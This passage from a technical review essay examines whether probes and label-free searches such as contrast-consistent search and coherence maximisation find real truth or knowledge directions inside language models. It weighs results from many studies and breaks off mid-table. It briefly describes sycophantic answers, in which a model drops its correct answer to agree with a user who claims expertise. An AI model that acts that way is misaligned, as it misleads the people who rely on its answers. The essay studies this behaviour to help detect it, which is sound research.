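Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that such probes fail because they learn the peculiarities of one dataset. A logistic probe fitted to TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then fitted probes to 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, whose task types (short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion) were not in the training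 data. With this broader training, a difference-in-means probe on Llama 2 7B was 70.5% accurate. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

This is good evidence that the tasks share something, though perhaps not truth alone. For many of the datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false answers to contrast with the original correct ones, so a probe might partly detect who wrote the answer. Their probes also combined activations from several places in the model, so the "direction" is not confined to one layer. Simply asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8% accuracy, and on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the best probe beat this baseline by only 1.2 points.

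Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes fitted to one kind generally worked on the others but failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe fitted to all the datasets together worked on every one.

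Post-training may have caused part of that failure. Probes fitted to the four kinds of truth other than ethics detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model but only 0.62 in the chat model. The Qwen models showed a similar drop under only one of the probe settings.

Ying and colleagues also offer a better way to compare two directions, a and b, than the ordinary cosine:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

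Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) are nearly opposite by the ordinary cosine, which is −99/101, or −0.98. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, because the activations hardly vary along the axis on which the directions disagree. Across pairs of collections, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Probes for different benchmarks can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still carry over.

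Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions of different generality by fitting a probe to all the collections, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process on what was left. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across every collection, so even a general truth direction is not unique. After removing these and others shared by some of the collections, they still found directions that worked on one collection but did about as well as guessing on the rest.

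Several partial directions can always be combined into one. If v₁ and v₂ are directions and h is an activation, then v₁·h + v₂·h = (v₁ + v₂)·h, so adding two scores is the same as scoring along the sum of the directions. But the sum need not correspond to a single property represented in the model. Suppose v₁ separates true from false in geography and gives every arithmetic statement a score of zero, while v₂ does the reverse. Their sum works on both subjects, although the model has two unrelated representations. A probe that works on everything it was fitted to therefore doesn't show that the model has a single representation of truth. Success on an unfamiliar kind of task is stronger evidence for one, so the 70.5% that Liu and colleagues obtained matters more than a higher score on familiar tasks would.

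The probe that Ying and colleagues fitted to all their data has another problem, because one collection counts true statements as lies. Its prompt asks the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person", so the user expects a false statement. To work both there and on ordinary facts, a probe must score "Paris is in France" high in one context and low in the other. Such a direction is closer to honesty, or to doing what the user expects, than to factual truth. Steering along a general direction also slightly weakened the preference for correct answers in the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, while steering along most of the specific directions strengthened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be blends of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not part of how it produces its answers.

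A direction that separated true from false on every subject would still not be a knowledge direction, because an ordinary truth probe places every statement somewhere between true and false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes. A probe with a separate class for statements on which the model has no information would come closer to measuring knowledge.

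A truth direction also scores statements rather than speakers, so a researcher using one to find a model's best-informed persona would have to score each persona's statements and compare the results. The comparison would be reliable only for subjects and kinds of reasoning to which the direction carries over, but a well-informed persona is most useful on questions too hard for people to label.

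## Can a search without labels tell knowledge from a character's opinion?

Labels aren't available for questions people can't answer, and those that exist include human mistakes. If labellers share a misconception, a direction fitted to their labels may track what a labeller would say, which is another character's opinion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a Llama model on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which people were only 60% accurate. The model reached 80% after training on correct labels, but did worse after training on labels from people.

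Labels also record what people think is true, not what the model has information about, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined way to label the latter. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

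### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher first turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each text. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" texts.

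Suppose an activation were a single number and there were only two questions. In the example below, the "Yes" texts average 5.0 and the "No" texts average 1.0.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Are cats reptiles? No | 1.2 | +0.2 |

Before the subtraction, the numbers depend mostly on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Afterwards, they are positive for the true texts and negative for the false ones.

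A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss penalises that by 0.25, but by itself it would allow the probe to classify both texts as false. Outputs of 0.98 and 0.02 give a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of only 0.02², or 0.0004.

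The probe's score for the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. A score above 0.5 may mean either "yes" or "no", because swapping 0.98 and 0.02 leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to pick the more accurate reading, though they also describe a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions of statements.

They tried the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets, average accuracy was 71.2% for contrast-consistent search, 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted so that each option came up equally often) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The search was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

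In another test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the model by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come more from the unfamiliar format than from the falsehoods. The test therefore may not show that a model's knowledge survives when its output is false.

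### Why any yes/no feature will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the two losses. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Take any such feature and call it h, with the value 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its losses are

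consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second loss is zero because, for every input, either h or 1 − h is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. The proof holds whatever h represents, as long as its value is always 0 or 1.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, but the tie remains. Suppose both texts in each pair end with the same irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed". The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for the word.

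| Question and added word | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Word probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? (Banana) | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Are cats mammals? (Shed) | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 |
| Are cats reptiles? (Banana) | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Are cats reptiles? (Shed) | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 |

In every row, both probes have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.0004. The word probe answers half the questions incorrectly, but this cannot be detected from the loss.

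A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Any probe can be turned into one that predicts a different feature with the same loss, by replacing its output p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the two features disagree. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 the same as outputs near 0.

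The theorems show that rival probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so a direction that only detected the word would raise both outputs. If both were 0.98, the consistency loss would be 0.92. To get a low loss, a linear probe needs a direction that combines word and answer, with high values for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed". Experiments are needed to show whether a model's activations contain such a direction and whether it is easier to find than one for truth.

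### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search alongside two simpler methods that use contrast pairs without the rule about negation. One applies principal component analysis to the differences within pairs and takes the first component. The other sorts the differences into two clusters. The main results come from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

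The first experiment used film reviews, which the methods normally classified accurately as positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Principal component analysis and clustering identified the added word instead. So did contrast-consistent search from many of its 50 random starting points, often with 100% accuracy. The combined direction was therefore more prominent in Chinchilla than the answer to the question. On a dataset of passages to classify by topic, however, the correct answer remained more prominent than the added word.

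The next experiment replaced the random bananas with opinions, which real datasets do contain. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, this happened only after the prompt had repeated her opinion several times.

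Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not have detected an opinion. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, so a probe could seem to track her opinion by detecting whether the two words matched. In either case, the probe failed to find the review's sentiment, but the result shows that a search can mistake a character's belief for knowledge only if the probe detected Alice's opinion.

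A third experiment removed the repeated word. The prompt showed Alice classifying passages correctly except when the topic was a company, and described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided giving "company" as an answer. Her view of a new passage about a company was therefore implied but not stated. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's answer for these passages, although they classified other topics fairly well. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

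This is better evidence that a search can find a character's answer. But each text in the contrast pairs ended with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", so a probe that predicted her wrong choice may have correctly identified what she would say, which is also a kind of truth. The search has no information about whether the researcher wants Alice's answer or the correct one.

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the introduction to the prompt, without adding a rival feature. They gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer. One introduction described a Professor Smith, who had instructions to read questions literally, research the answers carefully and avoid common myths. The searches were more accurate with this introduction than with none, especially the two simpler methods. The same instructions without the professor also helped, and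 the differences were less systematic in other models, so the result doesn't establish that the professor is a more knowledgeable persona. The introduction may have made truth more prominent without giving the model any more information. Without labels, a researcher could not have known which introduction to use.

### Does the search find consistency or prominence?

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers from contrast-consistent search with those from principal component analysis. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than this calculation predicted. This fits the original results of Burns and colleagues, in which principal component analysis scored 70.1% without using the negation rule, only 1.1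 points less than contrast-consistent search. However, the high agreement could also mean that some questions are hard for both methods.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help to explain the similarity. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one of the two losses removed. On film reviews, the full method was 87% accurate, compared with 81% with only the confidence loss and 60% with only the consistency loss. An output near 0 or 1 requires a large score, and large scores are easiest to get along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore makes the search more likely to find prominent features, and much of the method's success seems to come from this effect.

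A prominent rival can also occur by accident. Schouten and Bloem reworked the search to return a ranked list of directions and applied it to COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. In one question, a host serves dinner, and the model has to choose whether his guests were gracious or went hungry. The top direction was only 53% accurate. The researchers looked at its most extreme examples and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second direction was 70% accurate, so the search had found a direction that tracked the correct answer but ranked it below sentiment.

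Testers can also easily overestimate how much a search has found. When a tester chooses the better of the two readings, no probe can score below 50%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 70%. An untrained probe with random weights is a fairer baseline. On some easy datasets, such probes average about 75%, because if truth accounts for much of the variation within the pairs, almost any direction will pick up some of it. The 71.2% average includes harder datasets, so the two figures are not comparable, but a search should beat random probes on the same questions before it is credited with finding anything.

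In the quirky models, however, Mallen and colleagues found that middle-layer probes fitted without labels also carried over from truthful to untruthful contexts. A search can therefore find a direction that still tracks the truth when a character's answers do not. But in a truthful context the character's answers match the correct ones, so the search does not have to separate them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the two already differed in the data used for the search, as they might in a real collection of difficult questions. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that contrast-consistent search failed to generalise in basic ways, and they argue that the problem is conceptual as well as practical.

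### Searching for answers that fit together

Contrast-consistent search checks each question separately, but a model also has information about which answers go together. Wen and colleagues use this in internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels from which a pretrained model could predict each label given all the others. The score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

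Here P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the rest, I(D) counts the logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

One of their examples has four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so only four of the 16 ways to label the claims true or false are logically consistent. Two of those four mix standards, for instance by labelling honesty more harmless than lying but cheating more harmless than correct code. Suppose the model gives each label in a mixed set a probability of 0.5, and each label in the sensible set, which favours honesty and correct code, a probability of 0.9. The natural logarithms of the probabilities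 then sum to −2.77 for the mixed set and −0.42 for the sensible set, so the sensible set scores higher.

Real datasets have too many possible labellings to check them all. The algorithm therefore starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives accuracy on three tasks for Llama models.

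| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were correct in the first two tasks and came from individual human annotators in the third. On the blog posts, the method reached 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% from correct labels and far above human accuracy. Part of its advantage over contrast-consistent search may come from training the whole model rather than just a linear probe.

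Wen and colleagues say that predicting each label from the others addresses the objection of Farquhar and colleagues. Their TruthfulQA results give this claim some support, because the search came close to the correct labels even though labels that followed popular misconceptions would also fit together. But they did not add a competing opinion to the prompts in these experiments.

Coherence may not explain all of the improvement. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like. The post also warns that simple methods of this kind may fail where people hold consistent, prominent beliefs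 that are wrong.

Coherence is not specific to truth, because the same search can also find opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) gave a model a persona, such as a country or a political party, and searched for survey answers that fitted together for that persona. With these answers as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted national majority opinions on new questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% using examples from the real survey. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. With equally accurate but less coherent examples, the model scored about eight points lower on both surveys.

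So a character's opinions can satisfy the new score as well as the truth can. In this experiment the prompt named the persona, and the search did what the researchers wanted. But when researchers use a prompt to ask for the truth, the search could instead return the beliefs of a political group or of people who share a superstition, if those are the most coherent answers available.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such methods should work. In place of labels, the methods use the probabilities that a model learned in pretraining for different combinations of answers. They succeed when those probabilities closely approximate the process that generates the right answers. If this theory is right, a search can filter out scattered mistakes but has no independent way to correct an error that runs consistently through the training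 text. Krestnikov also found this weakness in his small models.

### Tests with prominent rivals

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods against rival features. Instead of coherence maximisation, they used a related method that needs less computation and repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tested probes trained to compare the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers, hoping the probes would also work on harder tasks.

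In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones, while the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a solution chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. The character's opinion did the most harm, as one would expect if a rival feature does more harm the more prominent it is to the model.

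Another test used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's results tracked leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, almost every method's results still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy, including those of the probes trained on easy labels. Only combinations of many principal-component probes were exceptions. On a third dataset, the prompt was about whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit. Most methods' results tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness, but those from the relative of coherence maximisation did not. That method can evidently follow a prompt in some cases where linear probes cannot, though not reliably.

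A knowledge direction should also give middling scores where the model has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on a mix of mathematics solutions and political statements about what ought to be done, which have no agreed truth value. Some methods ranked the correct solutions above the incorrect ones with an AUROC over 0.8. But for every method tested, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in the scores, so scores for the political statements were nearly as far from the middle.

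Coherence maximisation has not been put through these particular tests, and it performs much better than contrast-consistent search on ordinary benchmarks. But the objection still applies in principle, because an opinion can be just as coherent as the truth. The method finds the truth when the true answers are the most prominent coherent set for the model and the prompt. Checking this requires at least a few questions on which the truth and the rival opinion are known to differ. Such a check may be impossible for the questions that motivate searching without labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing.

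## Does the direction track truth, or confidence and ease of recall?

Even when no character's opinion conflicts with the truth, a direction can track the model's confidence or ease of recall instead of the truth. On most test sets, a score that follows either one will also separate true from false. To tell these properties apart, it helps to check whether activations reveal anything that the model's answers don't, and what happens on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

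### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. One collects plausible answers to a question, gives each a score based on information from the model, and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

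K measures external knowledge if the score uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if it uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge when a score from its activations ranks answers better than any score from its output.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

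| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

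Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When the score is the model's probability of writing the answer, "Volvo" beats three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each answer separately, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1, even though it gives its top answer a probability of less than one half. K therefore measures how the answers are ranked, not how sure the model is of them.

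The example may make the probe look better than it is, because both correct answers repeat a word from the question. A probe could learn from other products that a product's name often includes its maker's name. This clue is rarer for record labels and authors, two of the study's other subjects, but the probe did better than the output scores on those too.

The study used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a judge model mark them, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, and tested it on questions about different people and things. Across three models and four subjects, the probe had a higher K than every output score tested. The average relative gap was 40%, which would mean, for example,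 that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly if the best output score ranked 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This is hard to explain by confidence alone. The correct answers in the probe's training set were the model's own first choices, so the probe could have learned only to prefer likely answers, but then it would have given these answers low scores.

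Such knowledge is hard to use. The model's first choice was right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore depended on the researchers supplying the correct answer. A persona that made full use of this knowledge would have to write answers that the model hardly ever writes.

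*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also supports the idea of hidden knowledge. A linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. In some tests it did so without any labels for the statistic being estimated. But its estimates may have relied partly on related figures, such as a region's income when estimating its unemployment. In that case the activations contained useful information about the region, but not necessarily the figure itself.

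### What the baseline decides

Hidden knowledge is defined as requiring activations to beat every possible score from the output, and nobody can test them all. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on which scores are tested. For Llama, the probe did far better than both scores based on how likely the model was to write an answer. Its gap over the best score tested was only 14%, because the model did much better when asked to judge whether an answer was true.

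A paper by Armstrong and colleagues has two versions with different titles and baselines, which together show how much the baseline can change the conclusion. In the version titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to fit a direction from the activations for wrong answers to those for right ones, then chose the answer to each new question that scored highest along it. On school science questions from ARC-Challenge, this beat the output baseline by 9.7 to 32.0 percentage points across five models, and on TruthfulQA by 38.1 to 51.8 points.

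The baseline in this version was cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of each answer's words given the question, adjusted for length. The other version covers 12 models and adds a baseline in which the model picks from lettered options in the prompt. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it was less accurate than the best lettered-option baseline in all 36.

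Cloze scoring makes a model look less informed than it is. The probability of an answer's exact words depends on how common the wording is, and a correct answer shares its probability with other phrasings of the same answer. "Twelve months" may score badly because the model gives "a year" a higher probability. Having the model choose an option by its letter avoids this problem.

Lettered options also let the model compare the answers, whereas the direction scores each answer separately. A direction fitted to activations from lettered prompts might therefore do better. Still, if a model gives information when asked to choose a letter, that information is not hidden. The output scores that Gekhman and colleagues used also consider one answer at a time, so the 40% gap they reported might be smaller if they had instead used a prompt that listed the candidates together as the baseline.

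The five-model version also shows that a very consistent direction can track something other than truth. Armstrong and colleagues built a second direction by subtracting the activation for a question with a blank answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. They measured consistency by dividing the length of the average difference by how much the differences varied between examples. The second direction scored 27 to 60, compared with 8 to 15 for the one built from right and wrong answers.

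The more consistent direction was nevertheless much worse at choosing answers. On Gemma 2 2B, it answered 27.6% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Cloze scoring got 44.4% right, and the direction built from right and wrong answers got 66.5%. The more consistent direction mostly tracked the presence of an answer, correct or not.

The lettered baseline led on every collection except TruthfulQA. But a direction fitted to TruthfulQA's answers without the questions recovered 0.96 of the accuracy there, so success on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a direction reflects whether an answer fits its question. The result does not prove that the direction tracks wording, because many of the answers are full sentences that are true or false by themselves. Joshi and colleagues had a similar worry about how often "no" is the right answer in TruthfulQA.

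TruthfulQA is also unusual because its questions invite popular falsehoods, which makes a model's output a poor guide to whether its answer is true. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to 11 models and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. The probes did far better than both the models' own judgements of whether an answer was true and semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. On standard question sets, the probes only tied with these output scores, so a large advantage on TruthfulQA cannot be assumed to be typical.

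A stricter test combines many kinds of output information, then checks how much the activations add. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from the text of the question and answer, the model's probabilities, its stated confidence and how much its repeated answers agreed. They tested it on two computer security tasks with one Qwen and one Llama model.

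In the first task, the models gave the catalogue code for a weakness or a method of attack, and an answer counted as an error if the code did not exist. Adding activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, since the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. In the second task, a multiple-choice test, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the researchers added the full text of its response to the baseline.

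The activations helped in all four cases, so they contained some information that the baseline lacked. But probes alone had done better on the catalogue codes, where they added least to the baseline. A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much hidden knowledge it has found unless we also know how much we can learn from the output.

### False answers that come easily

Even a direction that beats every output baseline might track recall rather than truth. A model with no information about where an obscure singer was born might name a town at random. It might also say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an example that Cho and colleagues use. Both answers are false, but the second draws on a strong association between the city and the country.

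In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) call errors like the singer's birthplace unassociated hallucinations and errors like Sydney associated hallucinations. They compared the activations behind both kinds with those behind correct answers. Unassociated hallucinations formed distinct clusters that were easy to detect. Associated hallucinations largely overlapped with correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether the answer is true.

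This would explain why truth directions look good on ordinary tests. If most of a model's false answers are guesses, a direction that separates recall from guessing will also separate most true answers from false ones. But it will fail to detect errors the model learned from its training text, the ones a well-informed persona most needs to avoid. A persona that repeated common misconceptions could score as highly along such a direction as one that corrected them.

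The probes that did so well on TruthfulQA seem to contradict this, because popular misconceptions are surely associated with their subjects. Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained on measures of the model's uncertainty could not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so the TruthfulQA direction does not simply track confidence. But they trained the TruthfulQA probes on misconceptions, so the result may not extend to other learned errors. Probes fitted to one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets raised these to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

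The answer-only result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a probe may instead detect a trait of the sentences TruthfulQA marks as true, such as a tendency to deny popular claims, which has little to do with how the model recalls facts. A fairer test would use true and false answers that the model recalls equally easily, on questions that do not come from a collection of myths.

The words of an answer are not a reliable sign of the model's confidence either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B gave the tokens in its correct answers an average probability of about 0.90, and those in its incorrect responses 0.86. The five wrong answers with the highest probabilities averaged about 0.95. The incorrect responses included refusals, which the model tends to write with high probability.

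### Easy questions and familiar subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it answered. The probes beat both the model's stated confidence and baselines that used no activations. Such a probe might detect that the model has the relevant information, or it might detect that the question is easy. Naming the capital of France is easier than naming the capital of Burkina Faso for nearly every model, so a measure of question difficulty would predict success without containing any information specific to the model being tested.

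Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations. They also used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers and does not answer questions.

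On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own activations for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. The embedding model was only slightly worse on factual questions. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, much of the predictive power on factual questions remained. These probes therefore seem to detect mostly how familiar or difficult a question is for models in general.

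But in the factual tests, the models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected Gemma's private knowledge of a subject would usually predict Llama's success too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On those questions, probes on a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they closed only about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage in mathematics.

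The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of using a model's own activations. On these questions, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so any signal of Gemma's own knowledge would push a prediction about Llama in the wrong direction. But Gemma's activations could have this effect only if they contained private information about what Gemma can answer. The comparison therefore still supports the basic finding that activations contain some information about what a particular model knows, mixed with a larger amount about which questions are easy.

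Kazei compared probes with features of the prompt that involve no language model, including the question's words, length, subject area and any year it mentioned. Years matter because a model can't have learned about events after its training text ends. If all the easy questions are about earlier events and all the hard ones about later events, a probe can predict success from the date. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

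On 784 questions, activations from Qwen3-1.7B added little to the best prompt features. They improved accuracy in predicting whether an answer would be correct by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and 3.0 points on questions about earlier events, but reduced it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. These differences were within the normal variation between test samples. The baseline was demanding because, for the full set, it could also use Kazei's label for the expected difficulty of each question.

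The activations helped more in telling refusals from wrong answers, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The activations that produce a model's first word must reflect whether it is about to refuse, but whether its answer is correct also depends on the world. A direction that predicts refusals could be mistaken for one that tracks knowledge, because models tend to refuse questions they cannot answer.

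Kazei's gains were not small for every model. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, activations from Llama 3.2 3B beat the prompt features by about 25 and 21 points. On PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B gained only 4.4 points and the larger Qwen3-4B gained 5.8, so size does not explain the difference. Refusals do not explain it either, since about 83% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left them out.

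Kazei suggests that post-training may be the cause. Meta's account of Llama 3 describes a stage that trains the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly. This training might make the model represent more clearly what it has information about. If so, a direction close to a knowledge direction may be easier to find in some models than in others, and failing to find it in one small model is weak evidence about other models.

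### Comparing answers to the same question

Question difficulty can also distort the AUROC. Researchers often sample several answers to each of many questions and calculate a single "pooled" AUROC over all the answers. Most of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers in this calculation come from different questions, so a score can have a higher pooled AUROC because it is higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

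Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A confidence score gives every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1.

| Question | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
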